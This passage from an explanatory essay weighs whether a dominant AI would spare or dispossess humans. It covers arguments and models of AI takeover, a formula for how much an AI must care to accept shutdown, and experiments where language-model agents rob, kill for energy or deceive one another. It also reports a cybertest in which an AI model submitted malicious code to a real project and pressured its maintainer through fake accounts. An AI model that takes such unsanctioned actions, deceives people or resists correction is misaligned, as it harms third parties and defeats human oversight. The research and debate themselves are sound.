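Commenters on Yudkowsky's essay noted that Arnault has given about $100 million to charity, which is around 0.1% of his wealth, or two million times the fraction in the example. One replied that donors follow their own priorities, and that an AI might prefer to help its own obsolete predecessors. Another pointed out that an AI has to decide what happens to people because they already exist, whereas Arnault never has to think about a particular stranger.

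Yudkowsky says he means the comparison only as a reply to people who argue from the size of the solar system alone. The comparison doesn't settle whether an AI would care about humans at all.

### Would an AI care even slightly?

In *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), Soares argues that an indifferent AI could use both the asteroids and the Earth, as long as harvesting the Earth yielded more energy than it used. He adds that people who had built one superintelligence could build another, so an AI that left them alone would risk facing a rival.

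Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied in the comments that Soares should estimate how much an AI would gain by not sparing people. Christiano guessed between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources. Most of the loss from sparing people would come from delay, since industry that grew as fast as possible would ruin the climate people live in. He guessed that keeping the Earth livable would slow an AI down by about a month.

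If the gain is that small, even a very weak preference about whether people live or die would outweigh it. A trillionth of humanity's yearly output is about $100, and Christiano noted that people spend far more than that on preserving the environment or honoring gods they don't believe in. He thought an AI takeover had about a 50% chance of killing billions, but mostly for other reasons. AIs at war with one another might need resources quickly, and weaker AIs might kill people to win.

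Soares answered that his post was only about AIs with no concern for people. He thought it moderately likely that an AI would care a little about something like humans, but it might satisfy that concern by building improved imitations of humans. Carl Shulman, another researcher on AI risk, agreed with Christiano almost entirely. He also answered the worry about rivals by arguing that posting several superintelligent AI police to watch each person would take few resources compared with keeping that person alive.

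Soares and Christiano continued the argument under another of Soares's posts, *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*. Christiano's evidence was that humans, the only highly intelligent species we know of, care a little about what weaker creatures want. Yudkowsky had attributed this kindness to about ten peculiarities of human history, such as the need to trade favors, and thought AIs would almost certainly lack it. Christiano replied that a long list of separate causes makes kindness look less like a fluke, because other minds could have their own reasons to develop it.

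Soares doubted that even humans have the kind of care that people would need from an AI. He might spend $5 to give every fish what it wanted, but not if the same $5 could turn the fish into creatures that understood friendship. Christiano thought most people would try something else if they found that the creatures hated this kind of help. By the end of the exchange, Soares thought it somewhat more likely than before that an AI would keep people and alter them to suit itself instead of killing them.

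Another participant asked why an AI with a very slight wish to protect the weak would not have an equally slight wish to watch its enemies suffer. Christiano accepted that an AI might care about people in ways they would hate. His argument makes it look unlikely that an AI would be completely indifferent to humans. But if keeping them alive takes so few resources that a slight preference could decide whether they survive, a slight dislike could doom them.

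### What would people keep?

In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), published by the AI safety organization Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt estimates how many people would die if AIs acting against their developers' intentions seized nearly all power. He assumes they didn't acquire it through deals they mostly kept. He expects about half of the people alive to die, with a 25% chance that everyone does. He counts people as dead if AIs change them so drastically, without their informed consent, that they become someone else.

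He thinks there is about an 85% chance that the AIs would have at least a small motive to keep people alive. They might care slightly about people, or expect aliens they met later to give them something in exchange for living humans. He puts the chance that such a motive would exist and be enough to protect people from the AIs' industrial growth at about 70%.

A small motive to spare people could fail if the AIs were too impatient to accept a month's delay, or if they were in a race in which any AI that spared people would fall behind. The AIs might also never get around to acting on it. Greenblatt notes that people and organizations are bad at carrying out minor, low-effort priorities unrelated to their main work. A small motive would also do little to stop AIs from killing people to win or keep power, a risk he counts separately.

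These are guesses, and small changes in them matter. One commenter who reasoned similarly put the chance that AIs would care even a little at no more than 10 to 15%.

Greenblatt also separates several things that "sparing people" could mean. The table gives costs as fractions of everything the AIs could eventually use.

| What the AIs preserve | Rough cost | What people could still lose |
|---|---|---|
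| Digital copies of people's minds | About a trillionth, perhaps less | Their bodies and the Earth |
| Living people in shelters | More than the copies, less than the whole Earth | Their homes, land and the natural world |
| The Earth's environment | Probably less than a billionth | Ownership and political control |

If AIs preserved the Earth, they might not have to give up much more to let people keep everything they now own, because nearly all of it is here. But this is a tiny fraction only when compared with resources the AIs have yet to reach. While they are still confined to the Earth, the town's mine could supply a tenth of the zinc they can get this year. A patient AI with no rivals might accept the delay and buy the zinc or go without. An AI in a hurry could take the mine even if it cared enough about the miners to feed them.

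### How much would an AI have to care?

Mohseni sets a higher standard than survival, asking what would leave people as well off as they were before AI. The model's Proposition 3 covers an AI that no longer needs humans for anything. The AI seeks the highest total of:

(1 − α) × its own goal output + α × human welfare

Here α (alpha) is the weight the AI puts on human welfare. At 0 the AI cares only about its own goal, and at 1 it cares only about human welfare.

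Suppose the AI has all the bargaining power. For each extra unit of resources it gives people, it loses κ units of output, where κ is its capability. It will keep giving until the human welfare it adds, multiplied by α, no longer exceeds the output it loses, multiplied by 1 − α. At the point where people are as well off as before AI, an extra unit of resources adds *s*/*e* to their welfare, where *s* is how productive resources are in human hands and *e* is about 2.718. The AI therefore gives people enough only if:

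α > κ / (κ + s/e)

Mohseni also proves a lower limit that applies however the two sides bargain. The table works out both results.

| AI capability (κ) | Human productivity (s) | Share people need | Weight needed if the AI has all the bargaining power | Lower limit for any bargain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 10% | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 10% | 0.996 | 0.994 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.73 | 0.61 |

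A weight of 0.73 means that the AI values one unit of human welfare as much as 2.7 units of its own output, and a weight of 0.996 raises that to about 270 units. A more capable AI gives up more output for each unit of resources it leaves to people, so it has to put more weight on their welfare. If human productivity rises in step with the AI's capability, people need a smaller share of the resources, and the required weight stays at 0.73.

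The required weight depends on the units, because there is no natural way to compare paperclips with human welfare. The model measures welfare on a scale from 0 to 1. If the AI's output is measured in single paperclips and κ is 1,000, the required weight is 0.996. Counting the same paperclips in thousands changes κ to 1 and the required weight to 0.21, although the AI behaves exactly as before. Mohseni therefore attaches meaning only to the weight's rise toward 1 as capability grows with the units fixed, not to any particular value.

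For the same reason, a weight of 0.996 does not contradict Christiano. He measures concern by the fraction of an AI's resources that it would spend on people, and that fraction can be tiny even if the weight is close to 1.

If the AI finds twice as many resources, the weight required by the formula doesn't change. People need half as large a share, but each percent of the total now makes twice as many paperclips, so κ and *s* both double. The gift is a smaller fraction of the AI's wealth, but the AI gives up just as many paperclips, which is Yudkowsky's point.

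This holds if the AI values every paperclip equally. If each additional paperclip matters less to it than the last, an AI with a vast supply would lose almost nothing by making slightly fewer, so slight concern for humans could be enough for it to spare them.

Control is harder to get cheaply than food or sunlight, because people who can correct an AI might change its goal altogether. In another of Mohseni's results, people value control so much that no extra consumption would make up for losing it entirely. An AI with all the bargaining power then leaves them above their previous level of welfare only if:

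α ≥ ρg / (ρg + c)

In this formula, ρ (rho) is the chance that people with full control would correct the AI, *g* is how fully the AI achieves its goal, and *c* is the weight people put on control. If *c* is 0.3 and the AI achieves its goal completely, raising ρ from 0.1 to 0.9 raises the required weight from 0.25 to 0.75. An AI therefore has to care more to accept human oversight when that oversight works better. This is true even if the AI's goal is limited, so it might feed everyone and still refuse to let anyone switch it off.

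### Could an AI ever have enough?

The claim that an AI would need to be almost perfectly aligned assumes both that its goal is insatiable and that, as the AI improves, an extra unit of resources becomes ever more valuable to it relative to what that unit is worth to people. Mohseni tested 16,384 combinations of assumptions. About 42% required a weight between 0.9 and 0.9999 when the value of the AI's goal grew with its capability, and none did when it didn't grow. These percentages depend on the ranges Mohseni chose, but the difference between them shows that the claim depends heavily on the second assumption.

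In *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, part of their online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI with many modest preferences and one insatiable one would be insatiable overall. A person's wish for oxygen is easy to satisfy, but a wish to improve the world is not, so someone with both is never fully satisfied. Still, people who want endless wealth don't stop breathing to get it. An AI could likewise satisfy a modest preference for living humans first and spend everything else on its insatiable goal, as long as it valued the first resources spent on people more than the same resources spent on that goal.

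Yudkowsky expects companies to build AIs that are never satisfied with what they have. He thinks that if an AI escaped to the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, its developer would call it a failure and build another. He also describes a 2024 security test in which OpenAI's o1 model was asked to break into a program, but the program had failed to start. The model found a flaw in the test system, started a new copy of the program and made it reveal the secret text. This is good evidence that training on hard problems produces persistence, but the task had a definite end, so it is weak evidence about whether an AI would want ever more energy.

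More resources may not help an AI. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) shows that if an agent gains new options without losing old ones or giving up anything else, the best result it can reach cannot get worse, but it may not get better either. Acquiring and using real resources does require giving something up. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* (2026) adds that some preferences developers never intended would take little to satisfy, and that refusing could needlessly turn a cooperative AI into an opponent.

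Barnett argues in the discussion of *Consider granting AIs freedom* (2024) that as people become less important to the economy, AIs will find it easier to harm them but will also have less reason to. Hunter-gatherers almost never get in the way of anyone's plans today, though they might if they ran the world's major governments. Likewise, an AI that no longer needed humans might have no need to remove them.

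Barnett acknowledges that people needlessly kill wild animals when they clear forests for other uses. He expects humans to fare better because they can negotiate and make agreements, and because they might enhance their own abilities to keep up with AIs. He also agrees with Assadi that AIs would worry about becoming obsolete themselves.

A critic in the same discussion replied that an AI with no concern for people would keep looking for profitable ways to harm them. For example, it might start a pandemic if doing so would double its expected wealth, even with a 40% chance of getting caught. Barnett answered that AIs would add so much to the economy that people could retire comfortably even if some AIs extorted money from them.

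The comparison with hunter-gatherers works best for people whose land nobody else wants, but others did want the land in Tasmania. Mohseni agrees with Barnett that people lose nothing if an AI can get everything it wants without touching what they have. In the town's case, the AIs would have to find zinc, electricity and building land more cheaply elsewhere, and keep doing so as they grew.

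## What do people and AI agents do in experiments where they can trade or steal?

Researchers have built small games in which people or AI agents can produce, exchange or take goods, because nobody can yet observe a dominant group choosing between buying resources and taking them.

### People who fight over income

Hirshleifer's paradox of power predicts that the poorer side in a conflict will often narrow the gap with the richer one. Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith (1998), in *Do the Rich Get Richer and the Poor Poorer?*, tested this in 24 experiments with 279 participants, who divided their resources between producing and fighting. The results supported the prediction. But the players could not trade, and they fought by the same rules whether rich or poor, so the results apply less well to people facing a dominant group.

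### Property without police

In *Exchange, Theft, and the Social Formation of Property*, Kimbrough, Smith and Wilson (2010) let participants specialize in making some goods and trade them for others, but anyone could also take another person's goods at no cost. Chapman University's *Steal or trade?* (2010) describes a live demonstration in which students took one another's goods while using a chat room to coax and scold each other into playing fair.

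Some groups came to respect property even though nobody enforced it. Their members banded together, worked out what they could gain from trade, persuaded one another that theft hurt everyone, and showed by their actions that they would cooperate. Other groups failed to do this. When participants could also use private protection, they did worse on average. Kimbrough and colleagues conclude that property is a convention, which fits Assadi's description of it as a focal point. But every participant had goods that the others needed, so the experiment doesn't test whether the convention would cover people with nothing useful to sell.

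In a follow-up, *Learning to respect property by refashioning theft into trade*, Kimbrough compared people with simple programs that returned favors and learned by trial and error. The programs behaved like people when the rules protected property, but not when the rules allowed theft. The difference arose because people in five of six sessions invented "mutual taking", in which each person let the other take goods in return. When Kimbrough made this convention available to the programs, they adopted it and matched human behavior again. How AI agents behave while courts protect property may also be a poor guide to how they would behave without courts, where they could respect property either more or less than expected.

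*Experimental Tests of the Tolerated Theft and Risk-Reduction Theories of Resource Exchange* (Kaplan, Schniter and colleagues, 2018) found a similar shift from taking to giving. Participants could give resources away, try to take them, or defend what they had at a loss to both sides. Many began by taking but over time moved to giving and receiving in turn, which the instructions had not suggested. They had good and bad periods at different times, so each could expect to need the others' help. An AI population that never ran short would lack this reason to give.

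A history of insecure property can also make later trade harder. In *Historical Property Rights, Sociality, and the Emergence of Impersonal Exchange*, Kimbrough, Smith and Wilson had participants in three villages build a trading network to import a good available only abroad. Those who had first played without enforced property rights were worse at specializing and trading.

### AI agents that farm, trade or rob

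Experiments with AI agents replace the participants with language models, which choose each action after reading a description of their situation. An early example, *Artificial Leviathan* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2024), usually used nine agents running on OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Each day an agent could farm its land for food, offer a trade, rob another agent or make a donation. A victim could resist or concede. Conceding permanently allowed the robber to take the victim's food or land, but obliged the robber to protect the victim from others.

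In the standard runs, all the agents eventually submitted to a single ruler. The table gives each action's share of the total, averaged over 85 runs, some of which varied the standard setup.

| Action | Before one agent ruled | Afterward |
|---|---|---|
| Robbing | 39% | 4% |
| Farming | 48% | 74% |
| Offering a trade | 13% | 23% |

The peace after the change looks more like Olson's stationary bandit than free trade, because subordinates could not refuse a superior's demands. Agents offered trades more often, but they still accepted only about three in ten offers.

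The rules and prompts explain much of this. The prompts told agents to act in their own interest, and no agent donated anything. When Dai and colleagues restricted GPT-3.5 to its most likely responses, the agents only robbed and resisted. The agents were also close to equal in strength. An agent two standard deviations stronger than average would beat an average one only about 60% of the time. So the ruler's power came mainly from the rule that made submission permanent.

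### Two starving agents

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) put two agents next to each other, each with 20 units of energy and no source of more. Every step used up energy, and an agent that ran out died. An agent could share its energy or kill the other and take what it had. The researchers then added one sentence telling the agent that it was a player in a simulation game.

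| Model | Trials with an attack | Trials with an attack after the added sentence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% |
| Five other models | 0% | 0% |

Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the five peaceful models, shared its energy in 83% of trials without the added sentence and 100% of trials with it.

Masumori and Ikegami interpret GPT-4o's response to the sentence as a sign that its attacks came from a real survival instinct and not from playing a game. But imitation would explain the change equally well, since people write differently about starvation than about games. The researchers also seem to have run only six trials per model and prompt, because every rate is a multiple of one sixth. Five attacks in six trials are consistent with a true rate from about 36% to over 99%.

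Neither agent could produce anything, so a living neighbor was valuable only for the energy it held. The experiment therefore resembles the case of an AI that has no use for human work, except that the two agents were equally strong.

### When agents have something to offer one another

In *AI Agent Economics*, Zhang and Shang (2026) studied agents that could work for energy. They ran 24 worlds, each with six agents based on either GPT or DeepSeek models. Agents used 3 units of energy a day to stay active and could earn 14, 22 or 34 units by solving one of three daily cybersecurity problems. They could also send each other energy but could not steal it.

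In a separate world without paid work, the agents sent 83 messages but transferred no energy. In the 12 main worlds with paid work, they made 86 transfers, totaling about a seventh of the energy they earned. Many were gifts or loans to agents that were about to run out. Paid work did not always lead to transfers, since two of the 12 worlds had none.

In four other worlds, Zhang and Shang let agents continue after their energy ran out. Transfers fell to 1, from 41 in matching worlds where energy mattered. Removing the instruction to survive had little effect on support for agents that were running low, so in this study the consequences of an action mattered more than the wording of the prompt.

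In half of the main worlds, the agents also competed in an election for the power to assign problems. The winner gave itself more of them, and inequality was higher than in worlds where the winner had no such power. So even agents that cannot steal can use a position of power to favor themselves.

### Theft in a town of ten agents

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) put ten AI agents in each of five simulated towns for 15 days. The agents could choose from more than 120 actions, including giving away credits, stealing them, punching one another and burning buildings. The towns' rules banned theft, violence, arson and deception.

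| Model in the town | Agents alive at the end | Crimes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | None |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | Rose steadily throughout |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0, all dead within four days | Rose quickly until the agents died |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | Very few |
| All four models | 3 | 237, mostly early on |

The 237 crimes in the mixed town were 158 punches, 55 fires and 24 thefts. Two agents running on Gemini committed 216 of the 237. Most of the violence earned the attacker no credits, so it is poor evidence about whether agents take things when they would profit from it. The mixed town also had the most voluntary giving, at 4.4 credits per agent per day, compared with 0.8 in the Claude town.

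An agent's behavior may have depended on which other agents it lived with. Crimes made up 4.6% of Grok agents' actions when they lived only with one another but 0.4% in the mixed town. Akkil and colleagues caution that they report one representative run for each town and used cheaper models instead of each developer's best.

The crime counts also missed some ways agents got what others had. The Claude town had no thefts but the most confirmed deception. According to the town's own records, agents begged for credits in 18 cases by falsely claiming to have none. Those who gave credits consented only because they believed the claim.

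### When one agent has more power

In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, Borah (2026) gave four agents a shared pool of $120 for up to 12 rounds. After each round, the money left in the pool doubled, up to $120, but the pool collapsed if less than $12 remained. Agents could normally take up to $30 each. In some games, one agent moved last and saw what the others had taken. A "boss" in this position still had the $30 limit, while a "king" could take everything left.

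The table shows how often the pool lasted all 12 rounds, with five runs per model in each version.

| Model | Four equals | With a boss | With a king |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| o3 | 100% | 40% | 40% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 40% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 40% | 0% | 0% |

On average, the GPT-4o king took 30% of what the others left each round, and the GPT-4o-mini king took 96%.

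Taking everything was a mistake even for a selfish king. Each agent scored one point for every $3 it took, plus a quarter of the dollars left in the pool. If the other three agents take $15 each, a king who takes the remaining $75 scores 25 points and ends the game, while a king who also takes $15 scores 20 points a round, or 240 over 12 rounds. Thompson argues that a patient AI would tax people instead of seizing everything. That argument assumes the AI recognizes its own interest and acts on it, which several of these models did not do.

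In Borah's examples of GPT-4o and o3 games that lasted to the end, the king took little until the last round and then took a large share. Olson expected the same of a ruler about to lose power. But the pool grew back without anyone's work, so a king had reason to preserve it but no reason to value the other agents.

Agents can also have a bargaining advantage because they know more. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) tested a two-agent negotiation in which the supplier sometimes knew how urgently the other side needed a deal. A large information advantage led to exploitation, while a moderate one could make the market fail, as Fearon's account of private information would suggest.

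Competition between agents doesn't always prevent this. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026), a review, describes simulated markets where agents with competing profit goals divided up customers and colluded without an open agreement. If AI buyers did the same, a town selling zinc would face something close to a single buyer. The review notes that many of these markets had only two agents and fixed rules.

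### An attack on a real software project

AI agents have also acted against outsiders while pursuing a task, though this differs from choosing between trade and theft. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 by asking it to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI (2026) reports that the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer, but that no harm resulted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organizations in 9 of 43 runs. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the test in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). The model often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would hurt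 real people.

### How much can simulations show?

Language models learn from human writing, which includes Thomas Hobbes's argument that people escape a war of all against all by submitting to a ruler. When GPT-3.5 agents also submit to a ruler, they may be imitating that account. Imitating human writing could also make these agents seem gentler than later ones, if developers come to rely more on training that rewards results.

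An agent that "dies" in a simulation loses only its place in the game, so it might attack more freely than it would in the real world. Or it might behave better because it expects researchers to be watching. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but the grounds it gave were invalid. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to treat bad behavior as important evidence even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

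Researchers also have few ways to check whether a simulated society works for the reasons they propose. *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?* (2026) cites earlier work that identifies this as the weak point of such simulations. The paper responds by recording every payment in a ledger that keeps the total amount of money constant. This makes the accounts reliable, but it can't show that agents would behave the same way with real land or zinc.

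Under the same rules, agents running on some models killed for energy while agents running on others gave it away, so being able to take something did not by itself determine what an agent did.

### An experiment that would separate usefulness from the cost of taking

None of these studies varies how useful the weaker side is separately from how much the stronger side loses by taking. A new experiment could pair an AI agent with a person who owns a plot of land in a game. The plot is worth 100 to the agent if the agent installs solar panels there. In each round, the agent can hire the owner for 10, rent the plot for 40, take it, or do nothing. The owner can refuse to work or rent but can't stop a seizure, and can work only while living on the plot.

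The researchers would set the value of the owner's work at 20 or 110 and the cost of taking the plot at 20 or 90. The table shows which choice would earn the agent the most in a single round.

| | Taking costs 20 | Taking costs 90 |
|---|---|---|
| Owner's work is worth 20 | Take the plot, gaining 80 | Rent the plot, gaining 60 |
| Owner's work is worth 110 | Hire the owner, gaining 100 | Hire the owner, gaining 100 |

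Fixed prices would stop the agent from using the threat of seizure to bargain the owner down. A later version could let the two sides negotiate, to measure how much that threat lowers the price.

The writers disagree about what an agent would do when the owner's work is worth little and the plot is easy to take. Yudkowsky's argument implies that an agent indifferent to people would take it. If Thorstad's objection is right, an agent might hold back because it cares about people or rules. Assadi would expect an agent to hold back if other agents could see the theft and feared being next. To test this, the researchers should run some games in private and others in front of agents that could refuse to deal with a thief.

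The owners should be people who receive real money for what they still hold at the end, and the agent should earn computing time that it needs for another task. The researchers should also vary the prompt's wording and hide which round is last. With 200 separate games for each combination, they could estimate the rate of taking to within about seven percentage points.

However, they could not remove every penalty for taking that comes from outside the game. Even if seizing the plot costs only 20 in the game, the agent still runs on computers that people own, and its developer could retrain it or shut it down for what it did.
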